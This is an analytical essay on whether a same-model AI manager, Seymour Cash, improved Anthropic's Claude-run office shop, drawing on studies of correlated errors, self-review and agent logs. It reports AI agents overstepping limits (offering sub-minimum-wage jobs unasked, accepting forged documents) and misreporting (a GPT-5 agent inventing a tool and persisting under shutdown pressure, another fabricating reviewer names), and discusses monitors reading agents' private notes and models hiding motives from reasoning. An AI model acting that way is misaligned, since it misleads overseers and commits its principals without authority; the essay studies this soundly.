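When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge as a security officer.

Claudius had already named a wage when a colleague's objection prompted it to mention CEO approval. It knew the rule, or could at least state it when challenged.

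Seymour neither caught nor passed this error, because Claudius made the customer a written offer without ever bringing it to Seymour. There is no way to tell whether Seymour would have approved or refused the plan. The case is still a failure of the arrangement, because a worker that negotiates first and asks later can commit the shop before its manager hears of it. The more than 900 requests that Seymour did handle don't show how often that happened.

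The shop could have stayed within the law here, even without a wiser manager, if Claudius had been unable to offer work and had used a form to send any such idea to a person at Andon Labs.

### The known cases, sorted

The following table places the main cases from the office shops, including several from the deployment that Andon Labs described without naming its host.

| Case | What the manager did | Kind of outcome |
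|---|---|---|
| More than 100 refused requests | Turned down favours that Claudius wanted to grant | Caught where the refusal was right, added where the customer was owed the money |
| More than 800 approved requests | Agreed to favours | Passed where the favour was unjustified; number unknown |
| Fewer discounts, more refunds and credits | Approved other kinds of favour | Replaced, at least in part |
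| Onion contract | Praised the idea and drew up the terms | Passed, and perhaps added |
| Security job at $10 an hour | Nothing, because Claudius did not ask | Outside the four; a person stopped it |
| Gym membership cards | Repeated a guess of $500 a month as if it were a finding | Passed |
| Quarterly revenue gap | Got a subtraction wrong by $63.55 | Added |
| Delayed refunds | Filled its records with alarmed notes and tasks | Added |
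| Overnight chats about "eternal transcendence" | Joined in for hours | Added, since Claudius alone would have had no one to answer it |
| Branded hats sold at about half their cost or at some similar loss | Unknown | Impossible to place |

Apart from the refusals, the table shows no clear case of the manager catching a mistake. This is partly because people are less likely to write about a manager turning down a 30% discount, and because Anthropic was looking for flaws to learn from. The table is a fair guide to the kinds of mistake a same-model manager can make, but not to how often it makes them.

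The errors Seymour let through and the errors it added need different fixes. Better access to records might have helped Seymour with some of the requests it approved, but it would not have prevented the subtraction error or the overnight chats. The shop would have avoided both if it had not had a second agent that could chat freely and do arithmetic without a tool. Anthropic eventually stopped the chats with firmer prompts.

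### Whether the manager earned the profit

Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of its CEO, Seymour, and writes that the pressure from above "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It adds that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it finds unsurprising because both agents ran on the same model.

The company's video about the project gives a more favourable account. In Learning Library's transcript, *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker says that the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their underlying architecture changed, and that it then made a modest amount of money. The speaker also suspects that a Claude CEO and a Claude store manager were "just too similar". The two accounts are compatible, since the new agents included Clothius, the merchandise maker, as well as Seymour.

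The steady profits began only in October, so Seymour probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. By the time of Andon Labs' August report, the chief executive it describes, very probably Seymour, had been working with two operations agents for months, and none of the firm's agents had made a meaningful profit. But the heaviest losses came in April and May, according to The Decoder's description of Anthropic's chart, so a manager who arrived in early summer could have helped stop the worst of them without producing the later profits.

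Several other changes could explain those profits. The most obvious is the switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model lists work as an agent among its strengths. But every agent in the shop that ran on Claude got the new model, including the manager, so a change in Seymour's judgment would look the same in the accounts as a change in Claudius's.

Procedures seem to deserve more credit than the manager, and Anthropic shares that view. It considers one of its most effective changes to be a prompt that forced Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices and waits went up, but both became more realistic. The check applied to every new product request, while Seymour, the manager, could act only on what Claudius brought to it. The check also happened before Claudius gave the customer a quote, whereas by the time Claudius asks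 Seymour for an exception, a customer is already disappointed.

The shop had also changed what it sold. Anthropic thinks Clothius worked better than Seymour, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Even some tungsten cubes began to make money, which became much easier once people at Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes in-house. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid for the machine. If it didn't, part of the profit on cubes was a subsidy.

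Anthropic admits that the shop was also helped by the growing fatigue of its customers, who were Anthropic staff. Late in 2025 the company looked for new people to test the shop and found them at The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern's account of the next three weeks, which To Vima republished, is the closest thing available to a test of this explanation.

The newsroom began in mid-November with the older arrangement, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Claudius followed the rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. After nearly 70 journalists joined, it gave away almost everything and went more than $1,000 into the red. The model and its instructions did not change, so the number and persistence of the customers probably explain much of the difference.

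After about a week, the newsroom received Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash at the same time. Seymour reported that it had stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. This counts as an error caught late. Then a reporter produced forged company documents, Seymour accepted them, and everything was free again.

In the same few weeks, Anthropic and the newsroom each ran a shop with a Claude worker and a Claude manager, presumably both on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's shop made money every week and the newsroom's went bankrupt. The comparison is rough, because the journalists were trying to break their shop, it was already in debt when its second version began, and Stern does not mention a merchandise agent. Still, given both results, it is hard to believe that the manager was what kept Anthropic's shop in profit. We can't conclude from the newsroom's shop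 that a manager is useless either, because its better behaviour after the first week may have come from Seymour or from the new model, both of which arrived on the same day.

Procedures, a better model and calmer customers seem enough to explain the profit without Seymour. We can only guess whether Seymour helped slightly or hurt slightly, and Anthropic words its verdict as a guess.

### The figures nobody has published

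Anthropic has not reported the most important number, which is how many of Seymour's decisions were right. It has not said what share of the 800 or more approvals a careful person would have refused, how many refusals were unfair to a customer, or how many of Claudius's mistakes reached customers without passing through Seymour. If a worker sends its manager only a tenth of its bad requests, a manager that catches nine in ten of those still stops only 9% of the total.

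Readers also don't know the value of the discounts that stopped, the value of the refunds that replaced them, or the cost of running Seymour. Backlund complained to Latent Space that the two agents were "burning tokens" during their overnight conversations. AI companies charge by the token, so a second agent that talks all night adds a cost that could matter to a shop making a modest profit from snacks.

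An owner with access to the logs could fill the first gap in a day or two. One way is to draw 100 approvals at random, hide Seymour's answers, and have a person decide each request using only what Seymour could have seen. If the person would have refused 30 of them, the true share of bad approvals is probably between about 21% and 39%. The refusals are few enough to read in full. For each bad approval, the reviewer could then check whether the records Seymour couldn't see would have changed the answer, to separate poor judgment from missing information.

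Finding out how the shop would do without a manager is harder, but one shop is enough. For a few months, the owner could choose at random which weeks to use the manager, while keeping the model, tools and prompts fixed. The owner would then compare profit in weeks with and without the manager, after subtracting refunds, credits and the cost of the agents, and would keep credits on the books until customers had spent them. Anthropic and Andon Labs kept changing their shop, so nobody will probably ever know how Seymour Cash affected its profits.

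## Why a copy may miss the same errors

Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to both agents running on the same model. That explanation is right only if a different model in Seymour's job would have stopped more of Claudius's mistakes, and Anthropic's account of the shop doesn't mention testing one. An owner who accepts the explanation will probably buy the next manager from a different company.

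A manager can miss a worker's mistakes in two ways. It may be lenient and approve most requests, good or bad, whoever sends them. Or it may judge well overall but misjudge the same decisions as the worker, a pattern called *correlated errors*. Using a different model as manager should help with correlated errors, but it helps with leniency only if that model is stricter, and a firmer prompt for the old model might work just as well.

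### What a second look is worth

A standard formula for two events that tend to happen together keeps the two problems apart:

chance that both fail = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here p is the chance that the worker gets a decision wrong, and q is the chance that the manager would accept a wrong answer to that decision if shown one. The correlation between these two failures, r, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the manager and worker fail on exactly the same decisions.

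Suppose p and q are both 0.1. The square root then comes to 0.09, so the chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation (r) | Decisions that go wrong despite the manager | Share of the worker's mistakes that the manager stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

In all three rows, the manager would stop nine in ten bad requests if the owner planted them at random. But in the last row it would catch none of the worker's own mistakes, because this worker makes only the kinds of mistakes that the manager misses. A fair test therefore has to use mistakes the worker really made.

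A moderate-looking correlation can also mean that the manager catches none of the worker's errors. If the worker errs on 10% of decisions and the manager would accept wrong answers on 30%, this happens when r is about 0.51, the highest value it can reach.

A lenient manager can miss most of the worker's mistakes even when the two copies' errors are uncorrelated. With p at 0.1, q at 0.8 and r at 0, 8% of decisions still go wrong, and the manager stops only a fifth of the worker's mistakes. Seymour, which approved about eight requests for every one it refused, may have been this kind of manager.

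### Different models also fail together

Models from different companies also share more errors than an owner would hope, so shared weights are not the whole cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

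These percentages leave out how often two models both get a question wrong, so they are not values of r. They still matter when one model marks another's work, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a maker raised the agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

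Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) then tested the judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first needed a measure of similarity that excludes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure divides the agreement above that chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so unrelated models score 0. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

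Nine models then marked 39 models' written answers to hard exam questions, without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family, made by Alibaba, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger model made by Meta. The small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41% to the Meta model's 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for each marked model's accuracy.

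Both studies used exam questions and models from 2024 or earlier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten newer models on 280 chains of 20 coding requests, in which each request built on the code from the one before. On the first attempt, all ten models failed about 45 of the chains and all ten completed about as many. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of such chains would have been less than one. Some work is hard for every model, so r is unlikely to fall to zero if an owner replaces Seymour with a rival company's model.

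### Models that review their own work

The same study contains the most direct recent test of same-model review. Cuadron and Gupta, who work at Amazon, took 109 wrong pieces of code from each of the ten models and paired each piece with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 pieces, each in a fresh session. The reviewers were not told which model had written the code, but they could write and run their own tests. They gave the right verdict 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

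| Reviewer | Accepted of its own wrong code | Accepted of other models' wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu | 98% | 94% |
| Three GPT models from OpenAI | 68–82% | 37–52% |

The other four models showed no clear difference, but they accepted more than 90% of all wrong code, which left little room for one.

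Claude's leniency toward all work is a larger problem than the extra errors it misses when checking a copy. Opus 5.5 stopped 25 in every 100 wrong pieces of work by other models and only 9 in 100 of its own. A same-model pair would therefore miss 16 more errors in every 100 than a mixed pair, but the mixed pair would still miss 75.

The GPT reviewers were much stricter with other models' code than with their own, but hardly any better at telling good code from bad, so their results support Anthropic's explanation less than they first seem to. They also rejected 45–61% of other models' correct code, against 14–34% of their own. At the midpoint of each range, they accepted about 75% of their own wrong code and 76% of their own correct code, compared with about 45% and 47% for other models' code. In a shop, a manager like that would turn down more foolish discounts and, at almost the same rate,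 more refunds that the shop owed.

Some tests have separated a shared blind spot from plain leniency. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports one that used questions about medical images. Its analysis controlled for how lenient each reviewing model was, how readily reviewers accepted each model's errors, and which question was asked. Every reviewer was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

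Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used 37 models and nine kinds of problem to measure how much a reviewer adds. They subtracted the share of all answers that were correct from the share of accepted answers that were correct. If 60% of all answers are correct and 70% of the accepted ones are, the reviewer has added 10 percentage points. Models added least when they checked their own answers, a little more when they checked a closely related model's, and most when they checked an unrelated model's. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

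Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check themselves while they work, which leaves fewer errors for a second pass to find. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from one recent model family, compared with 1–2% for two older ones. If they are right, a manager copied from a worker that checks itself will mostly see mistakes that the same model has already missed once.

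A smaller experiment allows a rough estimate of r. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. One fresh Claude session found 56 of the errors. Adding a second Claude session brought the total to 64, while adding OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead brought it to 85.

Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the 150 errors, a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. The correlation between the two Claude sessions was between 0.36 and 0.49, depending on which of two later sessions supplied the second review. The copies' misses therefore overlapped more than the different models' misses, which were themselves far from independent, but the copies were still far from identical in what they missed.

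There is reason for some caution about Song's numbers. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The first Claude session was also unusually good compared with the other two, which found only 37 and 29 errors. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

Earlier research on whether models prefer their own writing has produced conflicting results. That question is different from whether they miss their own mistakes. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text. It also cites a test of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of models' safety with children, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models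 from their own family.

### Other reasons why Seymour might have failed

None of these experiments took place in a shop, and Seymour's failures have several possible causes that have little to do with sharing a model. Petersson suggested one when a host of the Latent Space podcast asked whether the problem was the model or the prompt. He said he didn't know, but his hypothesis was that "deep down they are still helpful assistants", however hard the prompt pushes them towards profit. When two agents talk for hours, their context windows fill up with each other's messages and hold less and less from outside. Petersson thinks they then drift back to behaving as they were trained to.

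This fits Backlund's account, in which a strict Seymour gave in to Claudius's stories of customers in difficulty. It also fits Anthropic's suspicion about helpfulness training. The company compares the agents' outlook to that of a friend who just wants to be nice.

Petersson's hypothesis and Anthropic's remark about the shared model suggest different choices of manager model. If Petersson is right, a model from another company may give in to the same hard-luck stories, because companies train nearly all commercial chat models to be helpful. Seymour should also judge well at first, get worse as a conversation with Claudius goes on, and recover if somebody restarts it with an empty context window.

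Three more ordinary explanations are just as plausible. Seymour may have had only Claudius's account to rely on. Its instructions may have been forceful but unclear, since an order to put profit first doesn't specify how to handle a refund. Or the model may have lacked a fact, such as the existence of a 1958 law about onions.

An owner can tell these apart by replaying old requests and changing one thing at a time.

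| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a model gives both agents the same blind spots | Use an equally strict model from another company, with the same instructions and records | It stops more of the worker's real mistakes, but no more of the errors planted at random |
| Training taught both agents to please | Show the manager the same request with and without the customer's story | It refuses the bare figures and approves the story |
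| The manager heard only the worker's account | Let it read the original conversation and the sales records | It now stops the mistake |
| The instructions were weak | Replace the general order with an exact rule, such as a weekly limit on refunds | It applies the rule, and still does so after weeks of appeals |
| The model lacked a fact | Ask a fresh copy about that fact directly | It doesn't know, and it decides correctly once somebody tells it |

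The new model in the first test has to be as strict as the old one, because a stricter model would stop more requests of every kind, as the GPT reviewers did. Replaying the requests also matters, because customers in a live shop would change their approach as soon as the manager changed, and the owner would then be comparing the two managers on different requests.

If a fresh copy in the last test does describe the onion law correctly when asked, the fact was available to Seymour, but nothing prompted its use. An instruction to check the law before signing any unusual contract might be enough. If no copy can describe the law, the manager needs a search tool or a lawyer.

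Nobody has published these tests for Seymour, but the known cases rule out some explanations. A missing fact can explain only part of the mistake with the onion contract, because the contract was a bad deal for the shop whether or not it was legal. Missing records cannot explain the praise for the gym membership cards, because the worker's message showed that the forecast was a guess.

Firmer prompts ended the overnight conversations and helped curb the discounts, so the wording of the instructions clearly mattered. Both results count against a strong version of Petersson's hypothesis, in which the model's underlying assistant-like behavior always overrides the instructions. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which an agent needs constant reminders to behave like anything other than an assistant.

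Some evidence also suggests that the shared model alone is not to blame. In June 2026, when Seymour and Claudius were both running on the latest Claude Sonnet, Backlund told Latent Space that the pair worked better than before. The agents still shared a model, so something else must have improved. That may not have been the supervision, since Claudius needed less of it by then.

The explanations are probably all true. Anthropic's remark is probably right, because copies miss each other's errors somewhat more often than different models of similar skill do. But in Cuadron and Gupta's results, Claude accepted far more wrong work because it was lenient in general than because it was extra lenient towards itself. If the same was true of Seymour, the choice of model mattered less than what the manager knew and how precisely its instructions specified when to refuse.

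### What a copy can still catch

There is still a good case for having a second copy. The same weights do not always give the same answer, and a copy with a fresh context window, different tools or a narrower job may catch errors the first one missed.

The best evidence for this comes from code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 116 medium and hard problems from recent programming contests. One model drafted a program. A second session read the problem and the draft, then submitted a final version without running any code.

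| Writer | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

A copy of GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of GPT-5.5's 33 failed drafts, which is evidence against the idea that copies cannot see each other's mistakes. Some of this gain may come from having a second try at the problem rather than from spotting errors, but Claude also had a second try at its own drafts and made no net gain. Using a different model did not reliably help either. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and fixed only 3 of the faulty ones, so a shop that replaced Claude with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer of Claude's work would have been worse off. In this experiment, the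 reviewer's skill mattered more than whether it was a copy.

A model also seems to treat a mistake differently depending on where it appears to come from. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes Tsui's tests of 14 openly available models, which often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the identical error when it was presented as somebody else's text. Tsui put the average size of this blind spot at 64.5%. The weights were the same in both cases, so a manager that receives the worker's proposal as a message from another agent should be better at correcting errors in it than the worker checking itself. The models Tsui tested were of an older type that does not reason at length before answering, and newer ones may differ.

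Song's own experiment on fresh sessions gave a weaker result. It used the same 150 planted errors and scored each review on the share of errors it found and the share of its complaints that were correct. A Claude session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the fresh session's score to show a clear difference. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over that single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run were unreliable.

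Cuadron and Gupta found that a fresh start alone did not help an agent whose code was already broken, but telling it about the failure did. After each failed request, they sent the agent a message saying only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at a repair. On average, this raised the share of chains that the agents completed from 51% to 59%. For the two models they tested further, naming the failed test once helped about as much as three rounds of that basic message. The messages came from hidden tests and contained information the agent could not have worked out by rereading its own code.

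This suggests giving a manager tools that draw on information from outside both agents. The code reviewers in the same study nearly always wrote their own tests, yet they did little better than chance. A test written by a copy can contain the same misunderstanding as the work it checks, but the purchase price on a supplier's invoice can't, because neither agent produced it. With access to the invoice, Seymour can catch a tungsten cube on sale below cost even if it would have set the same price itself.

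Narrowing the manager's task is sensible but has less evidence behind it. Lu and colleagues found that reviewers helped most with mathematics and logic, where a checker can follow each step. Even there, models gained little from checking their own answers. Still, a plea is less likely to sway a manager that has a narrow question to answer. "Does this sale bring in at least twice what the item cost?" has one right answer, but a model trained to be helpful may lean toward yes when asked "Should we make an exception for this customer?"

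The order in which the manager receives information may also matter. In an earlier pilot, Song set up a worker, a verifier and a director, and let each later stage see the conclusions of the ones before it. The later stages agreed with those conclusions. Song considers the pilot too weak to rely on, but acting on it would take almost no effort. The shop's software could show Seymour the item, its cost and the proposed price, record Seymour's decision, and only then pass on Claudius's reasons for wanting an exception.

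## Reading the logs for diverging aims

Two agents can share all their blind spots and still pursue different aims. Seymour Cash and Claudius both missed the problem with the onion contract, but they may still have disagreed about routine requests for discounts, where one had orders to protect the margin and the other had to keep the customer happy. If their jobs gave them different aims, the logs of months of decisions should show it, but few people have read those logs and nobody has published them in full.

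### Who read the logs, and what they looked for

In August 2025 the shops had more than 500 users, still few enough for Andon Labs to read almost every customer exchange by hand. Its staff also regularly looked through the agents' Slack messages. But the agents produced far more text than customers saw, because they wrote to each other, reasoned in writing before they acted and called tools. The firm therefore had other language models do much of the reading.

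The oversight agents that watched the shops live saw only a few messages at a time and therefore lacked context. These batches of messages overlapped so that an important exchange would not be split between two of them. For the occasional longer search, the staff exported an agent's history to text files, each as long as a reasoning model could process at once.

Andon Labs also sent the agents a scheduled message every day asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. The agents could write private notes too. The firm told them nobody else could see these, but its staff and the oversight agents read them all. The notes are the most promising evidence about the agents' aims, because they would expose a manager that praised Claudius on Slack but complained about it in private. However, the August report includes none of the notes or daily answers. The deception may also stop working, since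 Andon Labs has described it publicly and later models may have read about it in training.

The daily answers would be weak evidence in any case, because these agents didn't describe themselves reliably. In the same report, a shopkeeper agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon basket for a person to approve, but no such tool existed. When Backlund doubted the claim, the agent gave him the tool's supposed internal name and a list of its inputs. It didn't admit it had made the tool up, even after he raised the possibility of a shutdown.

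Written reasoning is a better guide to an agent's aims. Another agent, running on a small OpenAI model, told Petersson that a four-person team reviewed its prices. Its reasoning shows that it made up the four names because he had asked for them. Andon Labs tells its reasoning models to write summaries of their reasoning, but concedes that a more capable model could notice which text people read and keep its real motives out of it. Most of what the two companies have published about Seymour and Claudius is Slack messages, without the reasoning behind them.

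Using a model to read the logs has its own weaknesses. Petersson told Latent Space that the founders used to ask Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whether anything in the simulated shops' logs was worth posting about. For a long time it either found nothing or described things as exciting that turned out to be dull. Another weakness is that when an owner asks Claude to compare the aims of two Claude agents, the reader shares its training with both.

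Nearly all the reading was a search for misbehaviour, which is a bigger problem for this question. A manager that puts the margin ahead of a customer's goodwill and a worker that does the reverse are both behaving properly, so an oversight agent has no reason to report either. The published excerpts are also the alarming or funny ones, and Andon Labs cut irrelevant messages from the excerpts it released. These methods were good at finding extremes but poorly suited to finding a mild, steady disagreement about money.

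### Four differences that look alike in a log

Suppose a customer wants $5 off a $20 T-shirt. The two agents' messages about the request could differ in four ways, and only the last is a difference in aims.

| What differs | What the log might show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Seymour refuses in capital letters and Claudius refuses with an apology | Rewrite both messages in plain words and see whether any difference remains |
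| Tasks | Seymour plans next month's T-shirts while Claudius answers the customer | Swap the jobs and see whether each agent does what the other did |
| Decisions | Seymour refuses the $5 and Claudius would grant it | Give both the same facts at the same time and see whether they still disagree |
| Aims | Over many requests, Seymour keeps protecting the margin and Claudius keeps favouring the customer | See whether the pattern lasts for weeks and survives an argument |

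One conflict over one shirt proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently on two tries, and one agent may have information that the other lacks. Showing that the agents' aims differ takes many conflicts that mostly go the same way.

A difference in aims counts here even though it would come from the prompt, because an owner who adds a profit-minded manager hopes the prompt will produce that difference. But Anthropic had told Claudius to make a profit as well, so the two agents' instructions differed more in emphasis than in goal, unlike those of a buyer and a seller. The shop was therefore a fairly weak test of whether roles can give copies different aims, and a log without conflict would be less surprising there than in a negotiation.

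### Capital letters and a half-hour crisis

In the deployment with an AI chief executive, Andon Labs found that the agents' messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers. An operations agent wrote both kinds with the same weights and the same job, so a difference in tone is poor evidence of a difference in aims. Messages to customers were sometimes grandiose too, as when one agent told the man who ordered a $1 Cybertruck that his purchase would have a "LEGENDARY business impact".

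The chief executive's favourite word, "empire", came from its prompt, which told it to build one. It also took to writing "nuclear", and neither company explains why. Andon Labs thinks this kind of language escalates as models read their own and each other's messages and go one step further each time. It worried that the style could cause misunderstandings, but it saw no agent act on the talk of empire.

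The worst case was the chief executive's reaction to the delayed refunds, which only Andon Labs' staff could pay. After waiting about half an hour for the staff to answer, the chief executive noted in its reasoning that task 442 was blocked. It then wrote dozens of lines of capitals, skulls and lightning bolts, declaring the payment system annihilated and the foundation of the empire destroyed. It wrote many similar passages during the supposed crisis.

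The passage means that some refunds are waiting for a person. A human manager would have sent one reminder and gone home. Andon Labs observes that in extreme cases the sense of urgency is so strong that agents stop using their tools efficiently. That is reason enough to prevent such episodes. The shop's software could have marked the task as waiting for staff and hidden it until somebody replied.

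The subject of the outburst is better evidence of the agent's aims than its style is. The prompt had told this agent to be a ruthless, efficient boss, but it was raising the alarm because customers weren't getting their money back. Its list of disasters includes "Customer Recovery" as well as the survival of the empire. The passage comes from the agent's reasoning, so the agent wasn't writing it to soothe a particular customer. In the published part, the agent doesn't mention a sum of money or ask whether the shop owed any.

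This looks like the worker's priorities expressed in the manager's vocabulary. The evidence is slight, though, because a manager concerned only with profit would also want to pay the refunds a shop owes, since customers who have lost money once don't come back.

### The overnight conversations

Anthropic has published part of an exchange that was among those its staff sometimes woke up to. In it, Seymour announces "eternal transcendence" and the final achievement of a run of 12 hours and 47 minutes. Seymour says the business has gone from nothing to $527 plus an infinite "pipeline" across four continents in that time. Claudius repeats the announcement almost word for word and adds that 27 notes record the journey.

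According to Anthropic's account, the shops are in three cities on two continents. Claudius does not question the figure of four continents or the infinite pipeline, and lists both among the night's results.

By the four-part test, the exchange contains no divergence. The agents have the same tone, neither does a separate job, and they have no decision to disagree about. Claudius calls Seymour "CEO Cash", but little else in the messages shows which one was the boss.

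The style most likely comes from the model, because copies with no jobs behave in much the same way. A system card (a report on a new model's behaviour) that Anthropic published in May 2025 describes tests in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 could talk to each other about anything. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with thanks, emoji or stretches of silence. The word "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of 200 transcripts, with an average of more than 50 uses per transcript. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and called it a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into.

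A job does not reliably prevent the drift. When Anthropic gave the model specific tasks or roles in other tests, conversations still reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. The drop from nearly all conversations can't be attributed to the role alone, because the purpose of the conversation had changed too, and in the example Anthropic prints the other party was an auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the figures are compatible with the idea that outside demands limit the drift. Seymour and Claudius presumably had few customers to interrupt them at night, which also fits Petersson's hypothesis that long talks between the agents lead both to act like assistants.

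The favourite subject also varies between versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests of this kind, with 200 conversations per model and 30 turns in each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, the model Seymour and Claudius ran on at the start of phase two, at about 72%. For the later Opus 4.6 it was performativity, at about 46%, and for the smaller Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%. All the models received the same kind of open invitation, so the differences must come mainly from their training. An owner who upgrades both agents may find that they stop talking about transcendence but spend the night discussing something else.

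The logs don't support the claim that the two agents shared a secret aim and that business was a distraction from it. A conversation can end in the same place every night without either party steering it there, just as two polite people can take a long time to say goodbye. To show an aim, an agent would have to return to the subject after an interruption, or neglect an order so that it could keep talking. Neither company reports either behavior, and firmer prompts eventually stopped the chats.

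The goodbye comparison may be close to the real cause. When Anthropic let the two copies of Opus 4 end their conversation at will, the copies did so after about seven turns, usually before any of the spiritual material appeared. In both published overnight messages, the agents announce an ending, and Claudius offers a "final response and conclusion". If every Slack message from one agent prompts the other to reply, neither can end the exchange. Anthropic doesn't say whether Seymour or Claudius could close a conversation. Giving them that option, and limiting messages between agents when no customer is waiting, would be easy to try before rewriting the prompts.

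Nobody has said how common these nights were. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs once turned all the agents' traces into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. One group stood apart, and a language model labelled it with words such as "religious" and "existential". He didn't say how large the group was. The method would be of little use for finding diverging aims because it sorts messages by topic and tone, so a refusal and an approval of the same T-shirt discount would probably be placed close together.

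### A strict manager, for a while

The best candidate for a real conflict is the pattern Backlund described, in which Seymour was strict but gave in to Claudius's stories of customers in difficulty. The two would go back and forth until they more or less agreed.

Seymour and Claudius at first reached opposite decisions on the same request, Seymour to refuse it and Claudius to grant it, which is more than a difference in tone. But the conflict rarely lasted, and a difference in aims has to last. In Graham's description for CBS News, the two likewise negotiate and eventually settle on a price.

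Seymour could change its mind without simply giving in to Claudius. Claudius had talked to the customer and Seymour usually hadn't, so Claudius's message could contain a reason for an exception that a profit-minded manager would accept. For example, if a regular customer's order arrived broken, a discount on the next one may well be worth the money. If the two agents were learning from each other in this way, Claudius should drop weak requests about as readily as Seymour accepts strong ones. In the exchange Backlund describes, only Seymour changes its mind. Claudius may also have stopped asking for discounts it expected Seymour to refuse, which Backlund wouldn't have noticed.

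Backlund was speaking from memory, and neither company has published any of these exchanges. Without a transcript, it is unclear whether Seymour gave way because of a new fact, the fourth repetition of an old one, or the length of the conversation, and each would call for a different fix.

A controlled study of agents from several companies suggests that the length of the conversation is a plausible cause. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce (2025) had one agent act as a customer and another as a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each had its own instructions and private information, and their interests partly conflicted. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent dropped its role and took on its partner's. In one case, a customer's agent began to talk as if it were the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

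This happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model and the product. Claude Sonnet 4's rates fell between these extremes and varied by product. The switch typically came after seven or more turns. Models that reasoned before answering did it almost as often as those that didn't (32.8% against 37.7% on average), and more reasoning effort made no difference.

A model can slip out of its role even when the other agent runs on a different model. In the study's main experiments, the seller always ran on a model from OpenAI or Google, so Sonnet 4 was talking to another company's model whenever it slipped out of its role as the customer. An owner who replaces Seymour with another company's model should not assume that the replacement will hold out longer against Claudius.

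The parallel is limited because a customer's agent that starts selling rooms has lost track of its role, whereas Seymour was still speaking as the chief executive when it granted an exception. Shekkizhar and colleagues also counted cases with an automated judge, GPT-4o, which agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. That agreement is high enough to show that the problem is common, but small differences between models may not mean much.

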